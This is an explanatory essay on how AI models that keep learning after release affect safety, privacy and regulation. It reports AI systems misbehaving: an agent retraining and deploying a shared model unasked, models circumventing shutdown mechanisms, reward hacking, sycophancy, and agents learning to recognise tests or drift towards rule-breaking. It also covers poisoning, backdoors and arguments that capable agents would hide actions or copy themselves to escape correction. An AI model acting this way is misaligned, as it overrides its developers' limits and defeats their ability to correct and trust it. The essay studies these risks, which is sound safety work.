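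These results are less uniform than they look side by side. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested each with 1,840 harmful prompts (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). Both 8-billion-parameter models, one of them a Llama, stayed about as safe as before. One smaller model became less safe and another became safer.

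They also found a flaw in the safety measurements. A model that had just been trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful request with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Some of the reported loss of safety may therefore reflect incoherent replies rather than harmful ones.

Studies of medical models disagree in the same way. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), an UltraMedical model based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.2 on a measure of unsafe answers, compared with 1.6 for the original Llama and 4.8 for another medical version of it. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical's training consistently improved safety, while three other families of medical models became less safe. Fine-tuning on harmless data can badly damage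 a model's refusals. How often it does depends on the model, the training recipe and the test, so a company that fine-tuned its model every night would have little assurance that its refusals would stay intact.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the new data and recovered in later passes. A developer who fine-tunes once can keep training until safety recovers, but a live-learning system that sees each day's conversations only once might never reach that point. Nobody seems to have tested this, and small daily updates may do less harm in the first place.

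Older methods for preventing forgetting also help preserve a model's refusals. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-weight model, safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school maths problems in several ways. The table below gives results for six of these, with the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer in the third column and the share of maths problems solved in the last.

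| Method | What it does during or after the maths training | Unsafe answers | Maths solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing to protect safety | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| MagMax | Merges the safety changes and the maths changes afterwards | 16.0% | 22.8% |
| Learning without forgetting | Keeps the model's internal activity close to what it was before | 2.7% | 20.4% |
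| A-GEM | Corrects any update that would make stored safety examples worse | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| Dark experience replay | Mixes in stored safety examples, with the old model's scores for them | 0.5% | 22.0% |

Dark experience replay did best overall. It keeps a small store of harmful prompts x, along with z, the raw scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word. During the new training it minimises

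L = (error on the new task) + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) stands for the scores the model gives now and λ sets how much the second term counts. If learning maths starts to shift the model's reaction to a request for a bomb recipe, the second term grows and pulls it back. A store of 250 examples was enough. The method also held up when 30 percent of the new data was deliberately harmful, with 4.8 percent unsafe answers against 84.8 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

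In the tests with some harmful data mixed in, the protection raised the maths model's refusal rate on harmless questions that sounded dangerous from 1.3 percent to 14.4 percent. Alssum and colleagues also protected the model through only one round of new training, while live learning would need the protection to hold through hundreds. Even so, this obstacle looks technical. Developers know roughly what to do about it, but they still have to show that the solution scales.

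### One set of weights for everyone

To produce an answer, a group of chips reads a chatbot's weights from memory and multiplies them by numbers that represent the user's text. Reading the weights is slow compared with the multiplication, so providers process many users' requests together and read the weights once for the whole batch. This works only if everyone in the batch is using the same weights.

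Live learning would take far more storage if customers didn't share the same weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which is more than the memory of 12 Nvidia H100 chips. A provider that kept a full private copy for each of 100,000 customers would have to store 100,000 terabytes and load a customer's copy whenever that customer returned after a break. Learning also takes extra computation, since the chips have to calculate how to change the weights as well as what to reply.

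Small add-on weights make this much cheaper. With LoRA, the chips can multiply the whole batch by the shared grid W and then add each user's own correction, because (W + BA)x is the same as Wx + B(Ax), where A and B are that user's two thin strips. At the ratio in the earlier LoRA example, a user's strips for a trillion-weight model would take up about 4 gigabytes, which is affordable for a business customer but a lot for somebody on a free plan. The cost rises as learning changes more of the model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that Titans would need a separate memory module for each user, while HOPE could end up with nearly all its weights different for each user. The post predicts that providers will start with updates computed offline and shared among many users, as Cursor does. Custom weights for one company might come next, since a firm that pays a senior engineer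 more than $200,000 a year could afford them.

Shared weights are cheap to run, but whatever they learn from one user reaches everyone who uses them. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a paper of 16 September 2026 from the AI security company Irregular, describes a test system in which one model powered both a coding agent and an application the agent maintained. When researchers asked the agent to fix the application's wrong answers, it retrained the shared model and deployed it, though nobody had told it to train anything. Irregular then showed that a model updated this way could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source. In another test, the update removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes reached every service that ran on the model. If a chatbot learned live from two law firms through one set of weights, a client's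 name from the first could turn up in a draft for the second.

Deleting a user's data is harder still. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. A company can easily delete a line in an assistant's notes, but the sure way to remove data from the weights is to go back to a version saved before the data arrived and repeat all the later training without it. If a model updates every five hours, removing a January conversation at the end of the year would mean redoing about 1,700 updates. Companies may argue that weights are not personal data, but that is harder to argue if anyone can get the data back by asking the model.

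If each user had a separate add-on, the company could delete it when she leaves. Shared updates are the cheapest to run, but they also make it hardest to remove one user's data, so privacy pushes developers towards the more expensive separate add-ons. Notes avoid both the extra cost and the difficulty of deletion, which probably explains much of their popularity.

### What would remain if forgetting were solved?

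In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk first given in 2025 and updated in February 2026, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues that forgetting is already "less of an issue now" because large models have more room, add-on weights leave the original ones unchanged, and developers can replay old data. (Transformer reported some evidence that larger models forget more, so this isn't settled.) She sees safety work as the bigger obstacle. Developers design their release tests and much of their safety training for a model that doesn't change, and she says that reinforcement learning after the first round of training is too big and expensive to do repeatedly. That claim is too strong as stated, since Cursor does a little of it every five hours, but nudging a model towards better code edits costs far less than repeating all of its safety training.

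Chan also raises the possibility that the safety problems might go away if researchers solve continual learning "in the right ways", so that a model keeps its core values while it updates everything else. The replay results suggest that she could be right about refusals. Serving costs are also an engineering problem, and chips and software keep improving.

Poisoning is a different problem from forgetting, because a model that learns well from users will also learn well from users who lie to it. Solving forgetting could even make poisoning worse. Souly and colleagues found that clean training gradually weakens a backdoor, which is a form of forgetting. A model that forgot nothing would keep the backdoor, along with any private conversation that someone wants the company to erase.

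The company would also still choose what to reward. Nathan Lambert, who thinks continual learning will come from scale without any special method, doesn't want companies to offer it to the public on the current path. Transformer quotes his worry about "a rapid and personalized feedback loop back to some company-owned AI system". Social media feeds are the nearest existing example of such a loop. Lambert would welcome the technology if the companies' incentives were better. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, but a company that judged its models by hours of use might have considered it a success.

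Having each user's assistant learn only from that user would limit some of the damage, because a troll could corrupt only his own assistant. But the assistant could still learn to please its owner. OpenAI said it had seen cases where a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they do so broadly. OpenAI could see by the Sunday that its update had gone wrong because everyone had the same model. If one person's private model became sycophantic, nobody else would be using it to notice the problem, and that person might not want to complain.

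## Could letting a released system keep learning make it safer?

Freezing a model protects it from poisoned feedback and prevents further training from weakening its refusals, but it also preserves every fault the model had at release. Some researchers therefore argue that a system that keeps learning could be safer. Silver and Sutton list three safety benefits of continued learning at the end of their essay on learning from experience. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts on its own for months, and that an agent that has moved away from human data may be harder to interpret.

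### Keeping up with a changing world

A frozen system carries on as before when the world changes. Silver and Sutton give the examples of broken hardware, a pandemic, and a discovery that sets off a burst of new technology. An agent that learns could work around the broken hardware. It could also recognise that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it, which they think may matter even more.

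Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that reinforcement learning systems should never stop learning if the world is too complicated for them to have found the best behaviour in advance and they still receive a trustworthy reward signal. Checkers fails the first condition because a program has already solved the game, so more practice wouldn't improve its play.

Behdin and colleagues' best example is the American ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 let the algorithm that assigns drivers to passengers learn from live results. Sending a driver to the airport leaves one fewer downtown, so each assignment affects the next. Demand also varies by hour and season, and a popular concert can draw a crowd unlike any in the training data. With live learning, drivers completed millions more rides a year, passengers waited less, and Lyft earned over $30 million more in annual revenue.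 Behdin and colleagues also simulated a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A controller that stopped learning before the rust set in eventually failed, while one that kept learning kept working.

They conclude that fixed systems aren't a safer alternative, since a fixed system either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. But they show that a learning system will earn more reward than a fixed one, which makes it safer only if the reward measures safety. Lyft can count completed rides, but nobody has a comparable count of good advice from a chatbot. Another of their examples is a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes by repeatedly showing them the same kind of content. They use it to show that a system's surroundings keep changing, but it also shows that a system can earn more reward by changing its users.

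Counting human intervention as a risk is also odd, because most developers rely on it as the safeguard. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning, but they dislike that people decide when it happens. So a changing world is a good reason to update a system often, but a much weaker reason to do it without review. Even Lyft ran extensive tests before the worldwide launch, switching back and forth between algorithms to compare them. Its researchers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

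How fast a frozen system becomes unsafe also depends on the product. A spam filter can be out of date within days, because scammers change their tactics to evade it. A refusal to explain how to make nerve gas doesn't go out of date, although people find new ways around it.

*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post replying to Silver and Sutton, points out that an agent's ability to notice when people are upset could also help it work out when they are watching and which actions make them intervene. If its reward rises when complaints stop, the agent can get it by behaving better or by doing the same things where nobody will see them.

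### Correcting a faulty reward step by step

A frozen system with a badly chosen goal keeps that goal until somebody replaces the system. Silver and Sutton think a learning agent could be corrected gradually, because the user's feedback keeps adjusting the mixture of signals that makes up its reward. In the thought experiment where an AI told to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources, they argue that signs of human concern would change their agent's reward long before that happened. Managers already do this with people when they change a target that a sales team has started gaming. Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers.

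In April 2025, Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motivations, published a detailed reply titled *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but he thinks this safety plan would fail.

Part of his objection concerns reward hacking. If a fitness agent's reward depends on the steps that a wearable tracker records, the agent could get more reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes hours of sleep, it could drug the user, and if it includes Spanish exam results, it could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to pressure her into saying she is satisfied. He thinks adjusting the mixture doesn't help either. He calls a reward with 100 adjustable ingredients "a 100-dimensional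 snake pit", because every possible mixture rewards something dangerous if a capable enough agent pursues it.

Byrnes also argues that people will eventually lose the ability to make corrections. Developers currently train an agent, turn it off if they don't like what it does, change the reward and try again. This works well. In one boat-racing game, an AI learned to score points by spinning in circles while on fire, which a developer can fix by rewarding progress around the course. But an agent that is very good at planning would treat the developer's intervention as one more obstacle to plan around, which Byrnes compares to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. The agent might hide what it was doing, or copy itself somewhere the developer couldn't reach.

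Such an agent might act this way even if its reward function would punish it for doing so. Many reinforcement learning agents choose between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, and the real reward corrects that estimate only after the agent has acted. In an unfamiliar situation, the estimate can be wrong, and if the agent's mistaken plan is to escape, the correction comes too late. Byrnes points out that many people similarly refuse an addictive drug that would feel good, because they don't want to become addicts. In effect, they protect their present goals from their own reward system. That is sensible for a person, but a developer would not want an agent to protect its goals from the developer.

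Cursor's experience is consistent with both sides of this dispute. The company fixed the reward each time it caught its coding agent exploiting flaws in it, but Byrnes expects such fixes to keep working for some time. He also exempts today's language models from his harshest predictions because they get most of their behaviour from human text. His argument applies to much more capable agents that learn mainly by trial and error, and nobody has built one that could test it.

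One reader replied that developers may have to solve most reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable agents, which would make alignment easier. Byrnes agreed that ordinary training can probably teach models not to lie flagrantly, but he doubts that the same approach will work once the agent can anticipate it.

One weakness of the paperclip argument, even without deception, is that it assumes an AI powerful enough to use up the Earth's resources would still let people change its reward. Gradual correction is therefore most reliable for systems that couldn't do much harm anyway. It also depends on people objecting. In Silver's podcast example, the system changes course when it causes distress, but users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the flattering version of ChatGPT.

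### Does real-world experience slow AI down?

Silver and Sutton's remaining argument is that depending on physical experience may limit how fast an AI can improve itself, because it has to wait for the physical world. Even if an AI designs a new drug overnight, someone still has to run the trials.

Simulation removes this limit in some fields. AlphaProof practised without a laboratory because software could check its proofs. Much AI research also happens on computers, so its experiments need chips and time but not patients or harvests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

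Robotics is an intermediate case. Behdin and colleagues explain that simulators get friction, weight and camera images slightly wrong and leave out wear, so robots that learn only in simulation often fail on real equipment. Better methods still greatly reduce the physical practice needed. One method needed 5,000 real attempts to learn to grasp objects, while an earlier one needed 580,000. At one attempt a minute, that is about three and a half days of non-stop practice instead of more than a year.

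Companies can also collect experience in parallel. A thousand robots can gather a thousand days of practice in one day, and Cursor learns from hundreds of millions of requests a day. But more copies don't speed up results that take a long time to appear. For example, a trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, however many patients join.

The brake is therefore strong in medicine, weaker in robotics, and very weak in mathematics and software. This weakens the argument, because Silver and Sutton present the brake as a limit on AI that improves itself, and such an AI would work mainly in software. Silver's own company plans to train its AI in simulations, which would avoid much of the delay.

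The delay from trials is also no reason to prefer a system that learns after release, because a drug designed by a frozen model has to go through the same trial.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

A different argument starts from the machine's uncertainty about its goal. Most goals give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, because a robot can't fetch coffee, for example, once it is off. In an assistance game, the machine's only goal is to get the human what she wants, but only she knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) showed that such a machine can have a reason not to disable its off switch.

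Suppose an office assistant could delete a folder of old files to free up space. If the owner doesn't need the files, deleting them is worth 10 to her. If she does, it is worth −20. The assistant thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she doesn't need them. It has three options:

- It can delete the files without asking. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
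- It can propose the deletion and let her either approve it or switch the assistant off. If she always chooses correctly, she gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

Asking is worth 6 more than acting, so an assistant that cares only about what she wants will ask. It has no reason to disable the switch, because she will use it only when the deletion would hurt her. In general, if U is the value of the action to her, the machine's incentive to leave the decision to her is

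Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

The first term, here 7, is the good that would be lost if the machine switched itself off. The second, here 6, is the harm that would follow if it acted without asking. The incentive is the smaller of the two, here 6. If the human always chooses correctly, the incentive is above zero whenever the machine thinks the action could do either good or harm.

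Confidence and human error both change the result. The last column of the table shows the result if she makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

| Assistant's belief that she doesn't need the files | Delete without asking | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 99 percent | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

At 99 percent confidence, asking is worth only 0.2 more even if she never errs. If she sometimes errs, the assistant does better by deleting the files without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, but there too asking is worth less when the machine is more confident or the person errs more. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch. An overconfident machine would also deny its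 adult owner one.

The result depends on several other assumptions. The game assumes that the machine's goal is her welfare, and achieving that is the hardest part of alignment. Her decision must also be the machine's only source of information. Otherwise it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programmers' errors in the machine's model of human wishes can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed that a machine that knows things the human doesn't will sometimes avoid shutdown even if she is perfectly rational, because she may be about to stop something useful that she can't see. Giving the two a limited way to communicate can even make the machine defer less.

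The machine also has to keep track of its uncertainty, but ordinary neural networks usually give only a single best estimate. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved that tracking uncertainty matters when people make mistakes. In the file example, an assistant that stored only the average value of deleting, 1, would delete without asking, because it would expect only 0.9 from asking an owner who errs one time in ten. An assistant that also stored the 30 percent chance of a serious loss would ask.

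People may also have no definite value for the machine to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that if some human values can't be compared, the "true" scale that assistance games try to estimate doesn't exist. For example, an owner may have no number for how much she values her late father's emails against a faster computer. Benavoli and colleagues found that if a developer forces people to choose between things they can't compare, they may choose differently the next time. The machine then treats them as unreliable and has less reason to defer to them.

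Today's chatbots differ from the machine in the game. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned language models that beginning the next task would trigger a shutdown. Some, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority over user messages.

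So far, assistance games have worked at scale mainly in video games. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that helps people build in Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Other researchers want systems to obey shutdown commands without relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks safety goals above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. Nayebi also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so an assistant could switch off whenever its owner told it to and still give her bad advice.

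A machine that keeps learning from its owner after release can find out what she wants, which is the purpose of the game, but learning also reduces the uncertainty that made it ask. If six months with the owner raise the assistant's confidence from 70 to 99 percent, its incentive to ask falls from 6 to 0.2. That is fine if it has learned correctly, and more useful than asking about every folder, but it will be just as confident if it has learned the wrong thing. The argument also doesn't require changing weights, since a frozen model can ask for permission and write down the answer. Assistance games are a good reason to build machines that treat correction as information, but they don't show how or where a machine should store it.

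### Faster repairs and readable memories

The most practical argument for continual learning is that developers could fix mistakes sooner. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says developers could quickly retrain an agent after it behaved badly in an unfamiliar situation. That may work better than the usual stopgap of editing the model's standing instructions, which was OpenAI's first response when ChatGPT began to flatter people. Behdin and colleagues say developers could also teach an existing system new safety rules as governments introduce them, instead of training a new system from scratch.

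Fast retraining is useful, but it brings users new faults as quickly as repairs. The LessWrong post also warns that a method that teaches skills well may not teach good behaviour equally well. OpenAI could end the flattery within a day because it had an earlier version to restore. A company whose model had changed a hundred times since the fault began would have to find the last good version, and restoring it would erase everything the model had learned since. A developer can also repair a model quickly without letting it learn from users between repairs, which avoids most of the risks of live learning.

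The post lists other possible benefits. If an agent kept its memories in plain language, people could check those for signs of trouble as well as its current behaviour. One reader suggested that an agent's choice of what to remember might be harder to fake than its answers. Long memory could also improve an agent's reports about itself. Some developers train models to confess to misbehaviour, but OpenAI's reasoning models lose their earlier reasoning from the context window after they answer, so a model may no longer have the evidence it needs to confess. The post also mentions that continual learning could help automate safety research, though presumably it would help automate other AI research too.

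Learning through notes has the benefit that people can read the memories, since nobody can simply read a model's weights. The post suggests that some non-text memories might be easier to interpret than a model's ordinary internal activity, but this is a hope about future designs. The safety case for continual learning is therefore much stronger for a coding assistant with a notes file than for one whose weights change every night.

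### Goals that change during use

Before release, a developer can choose what a model trains on, removing exercises that reward cheating and adding examples of good conduct. After release, an agent learns from whatever work people give it, and some jobs reward bad habits. The LessWrong post compares this to how people who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople may get better at manipulation. A sales agent that updated its weights by training on its own results for a year could change in the same direction, even if nobody told it to mislead customers.

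According to the post, some agents will probably also change their goals by thinking about them. An agent that has to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where the two conflict, and it may respond by ranking one value above the other. Richard Ngo, a researcher quoted in the post, calls a broader version of this "value systematization". An agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler one, as some people move from everyday morality to the view that only total welfare matters. The result could be admirable, such as more concern for animals, or terrible. An agent that keeps learning could save such conclusions and act on them later.

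If many copies of an agent share a memory or a set of weights, one copy's conclusions, including new goals, could spread to the rest. Copies that want to influence the future would have the strongest reason to pass their goals on, so those goals might spread best. The post favours text memories overall but acknowledges the drawback that an agent can copy its own notes files far more easily than it can steal its weights.

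Several experiments support part of this concern. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested language models before and after training on data they had generated. Every model became less safe, and the losses accumulated with each round. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) found that initially well-behaved agents drifted towards bad behaviour when rule-breaking was repeatedly rewarded. The bad behaviour could also spread between agents, and current training methods gave only limited protection.

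An agent can become less safe even when its weights are frozen. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks, without changing their weights. The agents still behaved less safely when they used that experience in high-stakes situations. The study traces this to experience that is mostly about carrying out tasks, which in effect teaches agents to finish a task rather than refuse it. In an example from *SEABench* (2026), an agent that had updated its own setup gave away access information it had no need to share, while a matching agent that hadn't changed did not.

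These are good reasons not to treat a notes file as harmless. But the researchers built the tests to reveal failures, and they mostly measured a loss of caution. That falls short of an agent adopting a new goal, and none of these results shows value systematization. The post acknowledges that other researchers disagree with its view of value systematization. An agent might reflect only on how to do its work, or its original training might be strong enough to withstand that reflection. Agents can also change themselves without being asked to, as Irregular found when it gave coding agents routine maintenance work.

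How serious the risk becomes depends on two design choices that the post emphasises: whether people can read the changes, and whether the changes have a limit, so that the agent can't drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. A coding assistant with a short notes file does well on both, because its owner can read the whole file and delete it. A model that retrains all its weights every night, with nothing pulling it back towards the original, does badly on both.

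### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers usually give a model most of its safety training after it has learned most of its skills, and then they freeze the model. The post calls this a "last-mover advantage", because nothing later can undo the training. Live learning removes this advantage, makes tests before release less informative, and weakens a precaution that developers take much earlier.

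That precaution is data filtering, in which developers remove dangerous material from the text a model first trains on. A frozen model can still read about a dangerous subject in a conversation, but it can make only limited use of what fits into its context window. A model that keeps learning could permanently acquire the missing knowledge after release. The developer could filter the new data too, but an attacker could feed in the material one harmless-looking piece at a time, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the developer can inspect the whole dataset at once. Developers could also try to keep a model ignorant of ways to deceive its overseers, but a model that keeps learning might pick those up.

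*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) goes further and describes the loss of safety as a structural property of fine-tuning, since even harmless data can cause it. That seems too strong, because the Canadian tests of harmless fine-tuning gave mixed results and replaying stored safety examples can prevent most of the damage. The LessWrong post suggests a similar remedy, a little training in good character each day before the updated version goes out, so that safety training always comes last. Researchers would still have to show that this protects against slow changes in goals as well as the loss of refusals.

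The post predicts that AI companies probably won't give the public agents whose weights can change without limit, and that ordinary jobs will need only limited learning in a form people can read. Byrnes, whom the post quotes, believes that inventing whole new fields of knowledge would be impossible without weight changes, and the hardest mathematics or cancer research might need something similar. The post therefore predicts that companies will use the most freely learning agents internally and regularly give customers tested snapshots. Competition could change that, particularly if developers of open models released more capable agents without such limits. Otherwise, customers would keep using frozen models while the riskiest learning took place inside AI companies.

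## Can tests and laws written for a fixed model handle one that keeps changing?

Most current AI rules assume a finished product. The developer trains a model, freezes it, tests it, documents the results and releases it, and the results hold until the next version. Fazl Barez argued in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that people overlook the freezing step, although every later step depends on it. When a government institute tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its report is useful because the public will get the same model. If the model kept learning after release, the public would be using one that had changed since the test.

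### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check what they report.

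*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Companies with revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

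The large developers decide for themselves what counts as a substantial modification, as long as they publish how they decide. If a model were updated every five hours, on Cursor's schedule, perhaps none of the 1,750 updates in a year would be substantial by itself, but the model in December might behave quite differently from the one described in January's report. A careful developer would compare each version with the last one it reported on, but nothing in the act clearly rules out comparing it with the previous day's version instead.

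California's SB 53 is stricter about adding up computing power than MIRI's draft treaty, which doesn't say where one training run ends and the next begins. SB 53 counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and its developer updates it every five hours, using 10^22 operations each time. After 2,000 updates, or about 14 months, the total reaches 10^26. The next update makes it a frontier model under the law, and the developer must then publish a report on a model that people have been using for over a year.

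Training by customers is a bigger gap. The act's duties fall on whoever used that much computing power to train the model, so an insurer that retrains a frontier model on its own claims files seems to have no duties under it, however much the model changes.

Other parts of the act would work equally well for a model that learns. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, whatever led the model to misbehave. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, by default every three months. These summaries could matter a lot if AI companies keep their most freely learning agents in-house. Critical safety incidents include unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but it's unclear whether this covers people who poison a chatbot through its thumbs-up button, since the company invited them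 to vote.

California considered a stronger check, independent audits starting in 2030, but late amendments removed them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It puts requirements on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Act's code of practice also requires monitoring after release, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, so the European rules don't rest entirely on release tests. For high-risk products, the Act separately allows for changes that the maker set out in advance.

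### Training compute is already a poor guide

Compute thresholds were meant to pick out models for closer examination, not to show that a model is dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended them as a first filter and advised regulators to update them and add other measures.

The training-compute threshold has quickly become outdated. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June and expects it to cover more of its own models. Replying to *backslashN's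 Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong, another user pointed out that because McCandlish's statement covers only most Claude models, the largest ones could have used more than 10^26.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and help the rich laboratories. Four days before McCandlish's statement, he put the leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Forecasts of how many models the threshold would cover partly support him. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will be above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and the research group Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. But raising it would exempt more of the efficient models that Anthropic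 describes. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them, which is harder if a model keeps training while it's on sale.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that labs set limits partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first round of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea but noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. For the same reason, it wouldn't reflect anything a system later learned from its users.

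*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), by Georgetown University law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend, considers a future in which ordinary use lastingly changes what a model can do or tends to do. Measurements taken before release would then reveal less about the system people actually have. If every user's copy develops separately, there will be at least as many models as users, which he thinks could be "the nail in the coffin" of regulating AI model by model.

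The answer depends on whether each user has private weights. Cursor's users all share one model, so a regulator would have only one to examine, though it would have to do so more often. For now, better algorithms weaken compute thresholds far more than continual learning does. They have let models trained with under 10^26 operations reach the frontier, while Cursor's live training produced gains of a few percent.

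### How a test result expires

Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot that passes its safety tests and then keeps updating its weights. Over six months, security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting those flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, saying they are professionals doing authorised work. Most are telling the truth, so CodeBot, which trains on user satisfaction, learns that giving way usually pleases people. It may also learn to recognise the style of a formal test and behave more cautiously there than in daily use.

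CodeBot is hypothetical, but similar drift has happened in real models. ChatGPT became sycophantic, and some models stopped refusing certain requests after harmless fine-tuning. There is less evidence that models learn to spot tests while in use. Wilf-Townsend describes how a drug company or university lab could, without any bad intent, use a model for its own research and gradually teach it things that would also help someone make a weapon.

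The obvious remedy is to keep testing the model as it changes. Barez worries that the model would learn from the tests, and so might learn to pass them rather than to be safe. That is a real danger if testers question the live system, but they can avoid most of it by testing a copy with its learning switched off.

Barez also suggests keeping detailed logs of updates, separating the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn, and giving regulators a continuous view of how the model behaves. Another proposal is a drift bound, a limit on how far a model may move from its tested version before it needs retesting. It is hard to choose what to measure. A bound based on a general knowledge test, for example, would have missed the planted falsehoods in the vote-poisoning experiments by Hillel and colleagues. A bound on the weights would be easy to calculate, but a small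 change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

Barez would rather monitor the model's internal mechanisms. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those 50 after each update. This would take much less work than trying thousands of prompts and might catch damage before it showed in the model's behaviour. But current methods for finding such features only describe a model at one moment, and nobody has a mature way to track the features through a million updates.

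### Who answers for a model that its users changed?

In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer builds a general model and takes effective steps to stop it discriminating by race. A software company then adapts it for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses it for some time, and what it learns from her work causes it to discriminate illegally against clients, though she never intended that.

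She caused the change but is the least able of the three to notice or prevent it. The developer knows the most about such failures, but the version it supplied behaved properly. The software company chose to bring a model that learns into a business where discrimination is a known risk. AI labs are a natural target for regulation at present because they both understand their models best and control them most. Wilf-Townsend worries that if models learn from users, the party that understands a model best would no longer be the one that controls it most. Such learning would also weaken "entity-based" regulation, which supervises a company's conduct rather than each model, because important changes would happen after the company had finished its work.

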